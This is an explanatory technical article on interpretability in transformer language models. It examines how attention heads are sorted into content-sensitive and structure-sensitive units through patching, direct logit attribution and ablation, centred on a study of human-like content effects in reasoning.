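# Content-invariant and content-sensitive neurons in language models, and ablation tests of which ones produce human-like responses

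## What does it mean for part of a language model to be content-invariant?

Interpretability research tries to work out which parts of a language model produce which features of its behaviour. One way to classify the parts is by which changes to a prompt change their contribution. A part is content-invariant if its contribution stays the same when only the subject matter of a problem changes, for instance from a painting to a mountain, and content-sensitive if its contribution changes. Some parts also contribute differently when the structure of a problem changes, for instance when the prompt reverses who is north of whom.

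The distinction bears on an old dispute about whether reasoning means applying abstract rules. The subject matter of a problem affects the answers of both people and language models, which it shouldn't do if they reason by applying such rules. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) sorted internal parts of 15 models into content-invariant and content-sensitive, switched some of them off, and concluded that the content-sensitive parts are what make the models answer like people.

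### From a prompt to a score

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector then goes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to it. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon, a model with 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide.

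Information moves from one position to another only through attention heads. Each head compares the current position with the earlier ones, gives each a weight, and brings over a weighted mix of their contents. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) explains that the query and key matrices determine how much weight each token gets, the value matrix determines what information moves, and an output matrix adds the result back into the residual stream. So if the prompt contains "The painting is North of Ali", a head at a later position can bring over information about the painting, the direction, or both.

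Each layer also has an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}} \, f(W_{\text{up}}^{\top} x)$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream, $W_{\text{up}}$ maps it into a hidden layer that is usually wider than the stream, $f$ is a nonlinear function, and $W_{\text{down}}$ maps the result back. Each coordinate of the hidden layer is a neuron. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes a common interpretation of the block as a store of keys and values. A neuron's column of $W_{\text{up}}$ is its key, and its column of $W_{\text{down}}$ is its value. The better the stream matches the key, the more of the value the neuron adds to the stream.

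Researchers use the word "neuron" in different ways. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) notes that it can mean a single dimension of any activation, and Studdiford and Lupyan often use it for an attention head. It is clearer to keep *neuron* for the MLP coordinates and to use *unit* for any single part that a researcher can measure and alter, whether neuron or head.

After the last layer, one more matrix, the unembedding, converts the stream at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token. Only the final position counts here, because it alone has access to the whole prompt. And since every head and MLP block adds to the stream, the final vector is a plain sum (leaving out some rescaling):

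$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Big( \sum_k h_{\ell,k} + m_\ell \Big)$$

The starting vector is $x_0$, the output of head $k$ in layer $\ell$ is $h_{\ell,k}$, and the output of that layer's MLP block, itself a sum over neurons, is $m_\ell$. We can measure how strongly a model favours "North of" over "South of" by subtracting the second logit from the first. Each term in the sum raises or lowers this logit difference by some amount. Units also have indirect effects, because later layers take their output as input, but it still makes sense to ask what one unit contributes to one answer.

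### Structure and content

One test item from Studdiford and Lupyan is: "The painting is North of Ali. Ali turns around." Is the painting now north or south of Ali? It is still north, because turning around changes only the direction Ali faces.

Changing *painting* to *mountain* in this item leaves the correct answer the same, so it is a content swap. Changing *North* to *South* makes the correct answer "South of", so it is a structure swap. Studdiford and Lupyan require every content swap in their materials to preserve the correct answer and every structure swap to change it. The labels therefore depend on the question. If the question were whether Ali could carry the object home, swapping the painting for a mountain would change the answer, so the noun would be part of the structure.

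Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that the noun in the compass problem could matter because a painting brings to mind an indoor scene, where people rarely think in compass directions, whereas a city brings to mind a landscape in which north is a fixed feature. Consistent with this, their human participants did slightly worse on compass items about nearby things (58% correct) than about distant ones (64%).

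The definitions follow directly. A unit is content-sensitive if its effect on the answer changes under a content swap, and content-invariant if it doesn't. A unit is structure-sensitive if its effect changes under a structure swap; Studdiford and Lupyan say "abstraction-sensitive". Since a unit can pass or fail each test separately, there are four possibilities, here with invented examples:

| | North → South changes the unit's effect | North → South leaves the effect alone |
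|---|---|---|
| **Painting → mountain changes the unit's effect** | Sensitive to both: favours "North of" only if the thing to the north is a painting | Content-sensitive only: favours "South of" whenever the prompt mentions an indoor object |
| **Painting → mountain leaves the effect alone** | Structure-sensitive only: favours "North of" whenever anything at all is north of Ali | Sensitive to neither: inactive, or gives "North of" the same small push in every prompt |

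People who call a unit "abstract" usually mean that it responds when the relation is swapped but not when the nouns are. Content-invariance requires only the second of these. An inactive unit is content-invariant, and so is a unit that always raises the score of "North of" by the same amount, although removing the latter could change the model's answer when the options are close. Studdiford and Lupyan's verbal definitions cover only two of the four possible combinations: an abstraction-sensitive head depends on the relation and not on the nouns, and a content-sensitive head depends on the nouns and not on the relation. Their scheme has no name for heads that respond to both swaps or to neither.

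A unit can be called content-invariant only with respect to the content swaps that were tested. A unit that responds the same way to paintings and mountains may respond differently to dogs. Invariance also comes in degrees, so the line between content-invariant and content-sensitive units depends on the threshold researchers choose.

A model's answer can be content-invariant even if none of its heads are. Suppose one head adds 2 to the logit difference for paintings and nothing for mountains, while another adds 2 for mountains and nothing for paintings. The total is 2 in both cases. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that behaviour which looks abstract might come from content-sensitive machinery. A model's consistency across paintings and mountains is therefore weak evidence about whether its units are content-invariant.

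### Role-filler independence

A head in the bottom-left cell would show role-filler independence, which philosophers of mind have argued about for decades. This is the idea that a relation has the same representation whatever fills its roles, and that the fillers keep their identity whichever role they occupy. In "X is north of Y", the roles are the thing to the north and the thing to the south, and the fillers are X and Y.

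Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2022), in *The best game in town*, list the independence of a role from what fills it among six properties of a "language of thought", a format for mental representation that works somewhat like a formal language. They use the stock example of "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", which both contain the role of agent, filled by John in the first sentence and Mary in the second. Maps don't separate the two as cleanly, because moving the marker for a tree changes its position relative to every other marker, so what the map represents about the tree depends partly on where the tree is.

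The idea goes back to an argument that Fodor and Pylyshyn made against neural networks in 1988. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the argument in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*. A person who can understand a statement of the form *aRb* can also understand *bRa*, an ability Fodor and Pylyshyn called systematicity. They took it as evidence that the mind builds thoughts from reusable parts by operations that depend on structure, and they thought a system without such parts was very unlikely to be systematic.

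Researchers disagree about whether human thought works this way. In *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, a reply to Quilty-Dunn and colleagues, Lupyan (2023) argued that role-filler independence describes people poorly. Lupyan is also a co-author of the central study. In a nonlinguistic task, participants had to sort items by who acts on whom, and about 40% never found the rule in the time they had. Those who found it applied it more readily to new items that resembled the training items or looked like typical agents. If the role of agent were fully independent of its filler, these resemblances shouldn't matter. But the evidence isn't decisive, because participants who missed the rule under time pressure may still have had the role and not thought to sort by it.

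In the example of Ali and the painting, full role-filler independence predicts that the choice of noun doesn't affect difficulty. Long before language models existed, psychologists had found cases where predictions like this fail.

### Content effects in people, and then in models

A content effect is a change in reasoning accuracy caused by subject matter that is irrelevant to the correct answer. The standard example is belief bias in syllogisms. In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) asked 24 undergraduates whether a conclusion followed logically from a short passage. One pair of premises was that nothing addictive is inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. These premises imply that some cigarettes aren't addictive, which is hard to believe, but they don't imply that some addictive things aren't cigarettes,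 which everybody knows is true.

The students accepted 92% of believable valid conclusions and 46% of unbelievable ones. For invalid conclusions, they accepted 92% of the believable ones and 8% of the unbelievable ones. Validity therefore affected acceptance only when the conclusion was unbelievable, so the students were combining logic with belief. They judged 92% of arguments correctly when logic and belief agreed, but only 27% when the two conflicted.

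The Wason selection task, which Peter Wason published in 1968, is a second case. Each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible faces are D, F, 3 and 7. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a D always has a 3 on its back. The answer is D and 7, because only a D paired with a number other than 3 can break the rule. Most people pick D, but they pick 3 far more often than 7. When the rule is "anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21" and the cards show beer, soda, age 25 and age 16, many more people correctly check the beer and the 16-year-old. This benefit is inconsistent, and several studies found poor performance even with rules that seemed plausible.

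In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) tested whether models do the same. They wrote new problems to reduce the risk that the models had been trained on them, and gave them to 985 people in the UK and to five main models: Chinchilla, two sizes of PaLM 2, Flan-PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. All five models are now several generations old, so the results are best treated as historical.

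People and models were both so accurate on simple inferences of the form "if puddles are bigger than seas, then…" that content made no detectable difference to their scores, but it made a large difference on syllogisms. People and all the models were more accurate when the believability of a syllogism's conclusion matched its validity. Their main error was accepting believable conclusions regardless of validity, as Evans and colleagues had found. The syllogisms that were harder for people also tended to be harder for models, even after controlling for the type of problem.

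On the Wason task, people did no better than chance overall. Only the slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance, and only on realistic rules. The models were generally more accurate than people and usually did better on realistic rules too, although the improvement was only marginally significant for two of the five. When they made mistakes, people tended to choose the cards that the rule mentions, while the models more often chose a card to which the rule didn't apply. This difference is somewhat uncertain, because the models' errors were sometimes closer to the human ones under a different scoring method.

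Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for the overlap, but their data don't show which is right. The models may have picked up human mistakes from human text. Or people and models may each have learned that believable things are mostly true, an assumption that works well nearly everywhere except in a logic test. Studdiford and Lupyan found in 2026 that content still affected open-weight models in human-like ways, while the strongest models they tested, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, were more accurate than people and less like them.

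### Having information and using it

A content effect in a model's answers doesn't show which units cause it. The natural first step is to look for units that carry information about content, usually with a probe. A probe is a simple statistical model, often linear, that predicts some property of the prompt from a unit's activation. If it can tell painting prompts from mountain prompts, including prompts it wasn't fitted on, the unit carries that information.

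Traces of the word "painting" may appear in many parts of the model that don't influence its choice between north and south, because the word is in the prompt and attention heads copy material from position to position. Vegner and colleagues describe the same gap between representation and use for structure. One module may hold systematic representations, but the model can still fail if a later module scrambles them before they reach the output. Good behaviour can also mislead, as when some animals passed a test meant to show a grasp of "same" and "different" by reacting to how varied the items in a set were, which didn't require grasping the relation.

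To show that a model uses a unit's activation, a researcher has to intervene on it. They can replace the unit's activation on the painting prompt with its activation on the mountain prompt (patching), or remove the unit's contribution (ablation). If the logit difference changes, the model's answer to that prompt depended on that unit. Studdiford and Lupyan first fitted probes to the outputs of selected heads, which helped predict how many people would get each item right. They then ablated heads chosen in the same way, by setting their outputs to zero, and measured how closely the model's answers still tracked the human ones. A head could do well on the first test but make no difference in the second, because its output might vary with whatever makes an item hard for people while the model's choice between "North of" and "South of" depends on other heads.

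## How are units sorted into content-sensitive and structure-sensitive?

Studdiford and Lupyan sort attention heads by patching. They change one detail of a problem, copy a single head's activation from the changed problem into the original, and measure how much the logit difference shifts. In the first version of their paper, from June 2026, they began with ablation, ranking heads by how much removing each one changed the answer, and then patched the ten most influential heads to see what they responded to. In the October version, they skip the ablation and rank heads by what they respond to.

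### Minimal pairs

The procedure depends on minimal pairs, which are prompts that differ in only one respect. If two prompts differ in several ways, any of those differences could explain why a head behaves differently.

Each base prompt has six variants, three content swaps and three structure swaps. For "The painting is in front of Ali. Ali turns around", the content swaps replace the painting with a vase, a plant or a statue. The structure swaps put the painting behind Ali, to the left of Ali or to the right of Ali. The correct answer to the base prompt is that the painting is now behind Ali. The object's final position is the same in all three content swaps but different in all three structure swaps.

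Studdiford and Lupyan label the structure swaps "answer-flipping", but many of them don't flip the answer to the other option. The model chooses between "behind" and "in front of", so the answer flips if the painting starts behind Ali, but if it starts on the left, the swap moves it to the right and neither option is correct. Some content swaps also have problems. One replaces "box" with "bin" in "The box is in the bin", which puts a bin inside a bin. The noun also usually appears twice in a prompt while the relation appears once, so a content swap tends to change more of the text, and this alone could make a head react more strongly to content swaps.

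### Two scores for each head

Let $\Delta_p$ be the logit difference on base prompt $p$, and let $\Delta^{(h)}_{p \leftarrow s}$ be the logit difference on $p$ after patching in head $h$'s activation from variant $s$. The effect of the patch is the drop:

$$\delta^{(h)}_{p \leftarrow s} = \Delta_p - \Delta^{(h)}_{p \leftarrow s}$$

Both logit differences use the correct answer to the base prompt, even when the variant has a different correct answer. A positive $\delta$ means that the patch moved the model away from the base prompt's correct answer.

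Averaging over the content swaps $A_p$ and the structure swaps $C_p$, and then over all base prompts $P$, gives two scores:

$$\text{Content}(h) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \frac{1}{|A_p|}\sum_{a \in A_p} \delta^{(h)}_{p \leftarrow a}$$

$$\text{Abstraction}(h) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \frac{1}{|C_p|}\sum_{c \in C_p} \delta^{(h)}_{p \leftarrow c}$$

Studdiford and Lupyan then rank heads by the difference between the two scores. They label heads at one end "abstraction-sensitive" and those at the other "content-sensitive".

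In an invented example with one head and one prompt, the base logit difference is 3.0. After the three structure patches it is 1.0, 0.5 and 1.5, so the drops are 2.0, 2.5 and 1.5, and their average, the abstraction score, is 2.0. After the three content patches it is 2.9, 3.4 and 2.7, so the drops are 0.1, −0.4 and 0.3, which average to 0. The difference between the two scores is 2.0, so this head would rank as strongly abstraction-sensitive.

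### Signed and absolute averages

The content score in this example is exactly 0, even though every content patch changed the logit difference, because one change had the opposite sign and cancelled the rest. Averaging the absolute values of the changes instead gives a content score of about 0.27.

The June version averaged absolute changes, while the October formula uses signed ones. This matters more for content than for structure. Patching in a head's activation from a problem with the opposite answer should usually push the model towards that answer, so the drops have a consistent sign. But there is no reason to expect a statue to push the model in a particular direction relative to a painting.

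Suppose a head's only effect is to add an amount $c(n)$, which depends on the noun $n$, to the logit difference. Swapping noun $n$ for noun $m$ then produces a drop of $c(n) - c(m)$, and the reverse swap produces a drop of $c(m) - c(n)$. If every noun serves equally often as the original and as the replacement, the signed average is zero however strongly the head responds to nouns. The main materials aren't balanced like this, because the base prompts repeat a few nouns, such as *painting*, *box* and *Milwaukee*. The signed content score therefore mostly measures whether those nouns favour the correct answer more than their replacements do, rather than whether the head is sensitive to nouns.

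Signed structure effects can also cancel when the model makes systematic mistakes. For example, a model might treat compass directions as if they reversed whenever Ali turns around, so it answers "South of" when the painting is north of Ali and "North of" when it is south. Patching a head from the second problem into the first can then move the model towards the correct answer. This lowers the head's abstraction score, even though the head is responding to the relation.

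If the analysis followed the October formula literally, some heads with large but inconsistent content effects would rank in the middle, beside inactive heads. Some heads at the "content-sensitive" end might be there because they push towards wrong answers. But the formula may just be missing its absolute-value bars. The paper defines content-sensitivity in words as whether a head depends on the nouns, which fits the absolute-value version better.

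With absolute averaging, however, noise never cancels. Any change of wording disturbs a head's activation a little, and each disturbance adds to the score. The 0.27 in the example could be a real response to nouns or just the effect of changing any word. One way to find out would be to patch from a variant that keeps both the content and the structure, such as a light rephrasing, and subtract the average effect from the score.

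In the June version, the ten most influential heads in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model responded more to content patches than to structure patches, as measured by absolute changes, in all 11 categories of problem. The median standardised difference was 0.44. Noise and the amount of changed text both contribute to absolute scores, so the size of this gap is hard to interpret.

### Direct logit attribution

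Patching takes a lot of compute. The evaluation has 433 items with six variants each, and the Gemma model has 1,472 heads, so patching every head separately with every variant would take about 3.8 million runs of the model. The October version covers 15 models.

Studdiford and Lupyan therefore use a shortcut called direct logit attribution. Since the final vector is a sum of the outputs of heads and MLP blocks, each head's output at the final position makes its own direct contribution to the logit difference:

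$$d_h(p) = h(p) \cdot (u_{y^+} - u_{y^-})$$

Here $h(p)$ is what the head writes at the final position, and $u_{y^+}$ and $u_{y^-}$ are the unembedding vectors of the correct and incorrect answers. (In practice one also has to account for the rescaling before the unembedding.) The estimated effect of a patch is the change in this one term:

$$\hat{\delta}^{(h)}_{p \leftarrow s} = \big(h(p) - h(s)\big) \cdot (u_{y^+} - u_{y^-})$$

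This takes one run for each base prompt and one for each variant, about 3,000 runs per model, and covers all the heads at once.

Direct logit attribution counts only what a head writes at the final position, so it ignores everything the head does through later parts of the model. A head that copies "North" to a middle position, where a later head picks it up, may be essential to the answer and still have a direct contribution of zero. This limitation could affect one influential head described in the June paper. In the problem where soup sits on a table while Ali turns on the stove, that head moves information about the word "table" to later parts of the prompt, and it attends to that word more when the food is soup than when it is stew.

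It can also credit a head with an effect that never reaches the output. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) studied a four-layer transformer in which some heads consistently remove what earlier heads have written. If an earlier head's output strongly favours one answer, the method assigns that head a large direct contribution, even though a later head removes the output. Patching the earlier head might hardly change the answer, because the later head would remove the patched output instead.

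Studdiford and Lupyan compared the shortcut's estimates with real ablations of the same heads and found a strong correlation. This supports the estimates of which heads matter most, but it is weaker support for the sorting, which depends on the difference between two patching effects rather than on the effect of removing a head. A few late heads with large direct effects could produce a high correlation even if the estimates for early heads were poor. The errors may also differ between the two groups, since Studdiford and Lupyan report that content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, where more of a head's influence can pass through later layers.

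### Attribution patching

Another shortcut, attribution patching, does count indirect effects. It asks how much the logit difference would change if a unit's activation changed very slightly, and assumes that a full patch works in proportion. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the estimate as

$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot (a' - a)$$

where $M$ is the score of interest, such as a logit difference, $a$ is the unit's activation on the original prompt and $a'$ is its activation on the variant. The gradient $\nabla_a M$ measures how sensitive the score is to the activation, through every path in the rest of the model. A single backward pass, the same operation that training uses, gives the gradients for all units together.

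The estimate is approximate because the rest of the model isn't linear. In an early test, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared the estimates with the effects of real patches to the connections between units. The match was fairly weak ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the estimates were about twice as large as the real effects.

Attention is one source of error. An attention head uses a function called softmax to turn its comparisons between tokens into weights. When one token already has nearly all the weight, a tiny change has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero even though a full patch could move the weight to another token. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) found many units that mattered under real patching but ranked low under the estimate, especially among the queries and keys that feed into softmax. It corrects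 for this by calculating the change in the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model.

Zhang and Wang measured the error on the five units with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the full range of effects. The error was between 15% and 22% across five models on problems where the model must work out which of two people receives something, and between 42% and 69% on completing facts. The first range is probably the better guide for Studdiford and Lupyan's materials, because the researchers swapped one name for another in the first task but replaced a word with a random token in the factual task. Even so, one head in GPT-2 that ranked 7th by real patching came 27th by the estimate, which put its effect at less than a quarter of the true size.

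These errors often don't average out, even over hundreds of prompts. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that attribution patching tends to misestimate the same units in the same direction on prompt after prompt. In an example with GPT-2, four units accounted for 80% of the total error. A content score built from attribution patching could therefore misplace the same heads, however many prompts went into it.

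The regularity of the errors also makes them easier to correct. Zhang and colleagues actually patched units on a small set of prompts, learned each unit's typical error, and subtracted it on other prompts. This reduced the error in average effects on factual completion by 75% to 79%. Zhang and Wang add a second-order term that accounts for how the sensitivity changes during the patch. When they split the patch into five small steps, this cut the error for Llama 3.1 8B on the task about two people from about 20% to 3.5%.

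A sensible compromise for sorting heads would be to screen all of them with a gradient estimate, then patch those near the top of each list. This would take far less compute than 3.8 million runs and would include the indirect effects that direct logit attribution leaves out. It could still miss heads whose effects the gradient estimate badly underestimates.

### Sorting by activation alone

Some researchers sort units without looking at the answer. Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, looked for MLP neurons that respond to particular cultures in three models that answer questions about images. For each neuron, they counted how often its activation was positive on questions about each culture, using only questions the model got right.

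The ranking of neurons depends on how the firing counts are used. Suppose one neuron fires on 60% of the tokens in questions about Bulgaria and 58% in questions about everywhere else, while another fires on 20% for Bulgaria and 2% elsewhere. The first ranks higher for Bulgaria by firing rate, but the second is much more selective. Zhao and colleagues compared the raw firing rate with three measures of selectivity: the entropy of a neuron's firing rates across cultures, the distance from its average rate, and the gap between its top culture and the runner-up. They selected 1% of neurons by each method and ablated them on a separate half of the questions. Ablating the neurons with the largest gap between the top two cultures worked best for harming answers about the neurons' own culture while sparing the others.

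Sorting by activation takes little compute and doesn't require minimal pairs, but without them it is harder to know what a neuron is responding to. Questions about two cultures may differ in the food, buildings and clothes in the pictures. Zhao and colleagues removed one difference, language, by putting all the questions in English, so that they wouldn't find language neurons by mistake.

As with probes, a neuron found this way may have no influence on the answer, which is why Zhao and colleagues needed a separate ablation test. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, show how far apart the two kinds of sorting can be. They gave four models examples of seven relations, such as opposites (hot → cold) and plurals (cat → cats), in three formats: open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and multiple choice. They ranked every attention head in two ways:

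- By activation: a head scores highly if its outputs are similar for prompts that share a relation, whatever the format.
- By patching: a head scores highly if copying its average activation from good prompts into scrambled ones makes the right answer more probable.

The heads that represented a relation most consistently were mostly not the ones with the greatest effect on the answer. The two top-five lists had no heads in common in any of the models. The top-20 lists shared one head in two models, none in a third and four in a fourth. The top-100 lists shared between 6 and 39 heads, so the two rankings weren't entirely unrelated.

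A question's format is different from its subject matter, so this result doesn't directly test Studdiford and Lupyan's labels. It does suggest that their ranking would be very different if they had used activations. A head could represent "north of" the same way for paintings and mountains and still get an abstraction score near zero, because the score measures only effects on the answer.

### Heads that score high on both

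Ranking by the difference between two scores discards their size. Here are five invented heads, with absolute scores:

| Head | Abstraction score | Content score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.0 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| E | 1.5 | 3.0 | −1.5 |

B and C get the same rank, even though B has large effects on the answer and C has almost none. If relations and nouns interact, so that a head favours "North of" only when the thing to the north is a city, that head will probably look like B. You'd expect to find such heads if models represent relations differently for different content, as Studdiford and Lupyan think they do, but their ranking would put these heads in the middle, in neither group.

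E raises a different problem because it ranks as more content-sensitive than D, even though structure patches have a large effect on E and none on D. A high rank for content therefore means only that a head responds to content *more* than to structure. Studdiford and Lupyan find that ablating content-sensitive heads makes the model's answers less like people's, but the ablation may also remove some of the model's sensitivity to structure.

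Plotting the two scores against each other and setting a separate threshold for each would easily avoid this. Heads like B would then form their own group, and heads like E would no longer count as purely content-sensitive.

### Structure swaps also change the answer

Every structure swap changes the correct answer, and no content swap does. A unit's high abstraction score could therefore reflect sensitivity to structure or to the change in the correct answer, and it isn't clear which.

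Suppose earlier parts of the model work out the answer, and a late head only copies it to the final position. Both options are in the prompt, so the head might attend to whichever one the earlier layers have selected. Suppose also that the head adds $w$ to the logit difference in favour of the chosen answer, and that the model gets everything right. Patching from a content variant changes nothing, because the answer is the same. Patching from a variant with the opposite answer turns $+w$ into $-w$, a drop of $2w$. The head therefore gets a content score of zero and a high abstraction score, even though it doesn't represent north, south or any other relation.

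Direct logit attribution makes this worse, since it gives the most credit to heads that write straight to the output. If many abstraction-sensitive heads were just writing out answers, we'd also expect them to sit later in the model than the content-sensitive ones, which is the pattern Studdiford and Lupyan report. But we'd expect the same pattern if models process content first and relations afterwards, so it doesn't settle the question.

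A head that writes out answers can look content-sensitive as well. If the model gets the compass problem right for a mountain and wrong for a painting, the head will write "North of" in one case and "South of" in the other, and a content patch will have a large effect. Such a head is sensitive to whatever affects the components before it. This makes the June finding about the ten most influential heads harder to interpret, because those heads may be where content affects the answer, or they may be passing on an effect that arose earlier.

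Studdiford and Lupyan's second set of materials consists of six scenarios, each with 16 nouns. In the compass scenario, the structural contrast replaces "North of Ali" with "in front of Ali", which changes the possible answers from "North of" and "South of" to "behind" and "in front of". A head that copies answers would carry different words in the two prompts, so patching it could change the logit difference even if the head had no information about the problem's frame of reference.

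Separating structure from answers requires problems that differ in structure but have the same answer. For example, in "The painting is South of Ali. Ali walks South past the painting", the painting ends up north of Ali. The answer is the same if the painting starts north of Ali and Ali turns around. A head that only writes out "North of" should contribute the same amount to both problems, but a head that responds to the starting relation should not. Studdiford and Lupyan define a structure swap as one that changes the answer, so their swaps can't include pairs like this. Some experiments on abstract rules, however, do vary the rule separately from the answer.

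## What does ablating a unit show?

Researchers ablate a unit to find out what the model would do without it. They can't simply remove the unit, because later layers take a number from every unit as input. Instead, they replace its activation with another value, which was zero in Studdiford and Lupyan's study. Different replacement values can give opposite results for the same unit.

### Five replacement values

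It helps to split a unit's activation on a prompt $x$ into two parts:

$$a(x) = b + s(x)$$

Here $b$ is the unit's average over a set of prompts, and $s(x)$ is how far this particular prompt moves it from that average. Suppose the rest of the model converts the activation into logit difference at a rate $w$, so that the unit contributes $w(b + s(x))$. Each kind of ablation then removes a different part of this contribution:

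| Ablation | Replacement value | Drop in logit difference | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | $w(b + s(x))$ | Whether the answer depends on the unit being active at all |
| Mean | The average, $b$ | $w\,s(x)$ | Whether the answer depends on how the unit varies between prompts |
| Resampling | Its value on a random other prompt $x'$ | $w(s(x) - s(x'))$ | Whether the activation has to fit this prompt rather than another |
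| Patching | Its value on a chosen prompt $x^*$ | $w(s(x) - s(x^*))$ | Whether a specific difference between two prompts reaches the answer through the unit |
| Optimal | A constant $c$, fitted to do the least harm | $w(b + s(x) - c)$ | How well the model could do if the unit never varied |

Only zero ablation always removes all of $b$. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 2.6 when the object is a painting and 2.4 when it is a mountain. Zeroing it on a painting prompt removes 2.6 units of activation, while patching in the mountain value removes 0.2. A researcher who only zeroed the neuron would see a large drop on painting prompts and might conclude that it represents paintings, even though over 90% of the activation they removed is also present for mountains.

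### Harm from the replacement value itself

The table assumes that the rest of the model is linear. In a real model, an unusual value can also disrupt the later layers. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways ablation does harm. Deletion removes information that the unit carried about the prompt. Spoofing inserts false information, which makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or puts the model into a state that never occurred in training.

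Setting a neuron to zero can do the second kind of harm. If its activation always lies between 2 and 3, the later layers never received a zero from it during training, and the model may fail for reasons unrelated to the neuron's function. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zero has no special meaning as an activation. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, plotted the activations of individual coordinates inside attention heads. Most were spread evenly around zero, but a minority were not, including one with two peaks, neither of them at zero. The average of such a unit can fall between the peaks, at a value it rarely takes, so mean ablation can cause the same problem. According to *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Chan and colleagues argued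 in 2022 for using activations from other inputs because zeros and averages both take the model too far from states it can actually be in.

Activations taken from other inputs can be poor replacement values if the inputs are poorly chosen. Pochinkov and colleagues ablated a random half of these coordinates in the language model Mistral 7B. Its accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60% to 48% when they replaced the activations with zeros, and to 50% when they used averages. It fell to between 18% and 27% when they used activations from random characters, random tokens or generated text.

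Li and Janson's solution is to search for the least harmful constant:

$$c^* = \arg\min_{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M(x;\, a \leftarrow c),\; M(x)\big)\big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M(x; a \leftarrow c)$ is its prediction with the unit fixed at $c$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the two. Gradient descent, usually starting from the unit's average value, is used to find $c^*$, the constant that does the least harm on average. No other replacement that ignores the prompt can do less harm on average, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants and can't beat the best one. The fitted constant removes as much information about the prompt as zeros, averages or random resampling do, so any extra harm from those methods must be spoofing.

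By this measure, spoofing accounts for much of the harm that other ablation methods cause. Li and Janson tested the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on working out which of two people receives something. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much harm as zeroing, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation.

However, GPT-2 may be an extreme case. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared zero and mean ablation in seven models. The effects of the two methods had a correlation of about 0.99 in five of the models, but only 0.77 in Gemma and 0.54 in GPT-2. Average activations were very close to zero in the five models and often far from it in GPT-2. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads in Llama 3.1 8B that mattered most for school mathematics, and the score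 fell by 41 points with zero ablation and 36 with mean ablation. Li and Subramani's *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.97 for heads and MLP blocks, and between 0.80 and 0.86 for single neurons, in five models of up to 4 billion parameters. So zeroing a head is often a reasonable approximation to mean ablation, but researchers need to measure the head's usual output to know when.

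Patching tends to have larger effects than zero or mean ablation. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) selected the neurons in Qwen2.5-32B that mattered most for each of a range of tasks. Ablating the neurons for one language task lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 8.5 points with zeros, 6.2 with averages and 19.6 with values from a prompt that had the opposite answer. All three methods supported the conclusion that neurons selected for one task matter mostly for tasks of the same kind, but the sizes of their effects aren't comparable. Han and colleagues call a value from the opposite prompt "actively misleading". In the table's notation, if $s(x^*) = -s(x)$, patching removes $2w\,s(x)$, twice as much as mean ablation. Accuracy can exaggerate the gap further, because an answer changes only when the logit difference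 crosses zero.

### Necessity and sufficiency

If ablating a unit breaks a correct answer, the unit's normal activation was necessary for that answer, at least relative to the value that replaced it. To test whether the activation is sufficient, a researcher runs the model on a prompt that leads to a different answer, inserts the unit's activation from the original prompt, and checks whether the model gives the original answer.

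Heimersheim and Nanda explain why a component can be necessary without being sufficient, and vice versa. In the problem where the painting is south of Ali and Ali walks south past it, suppose one head brings over the starting relation, another brings over the movement, and a later neuron needs both to favour "North of". Ablating either head stops the neuron from favouring that answer, so both heads are necessary. But neither is sufficient, because inserting one head's activation into an unrelated prompt doesn't supply the other head's information. Now suppose two heads both carry the finished answer and each is sufficient to produce it. Neither is necessary, so a researcher who ablates them one at a time might conclude that neither matters.

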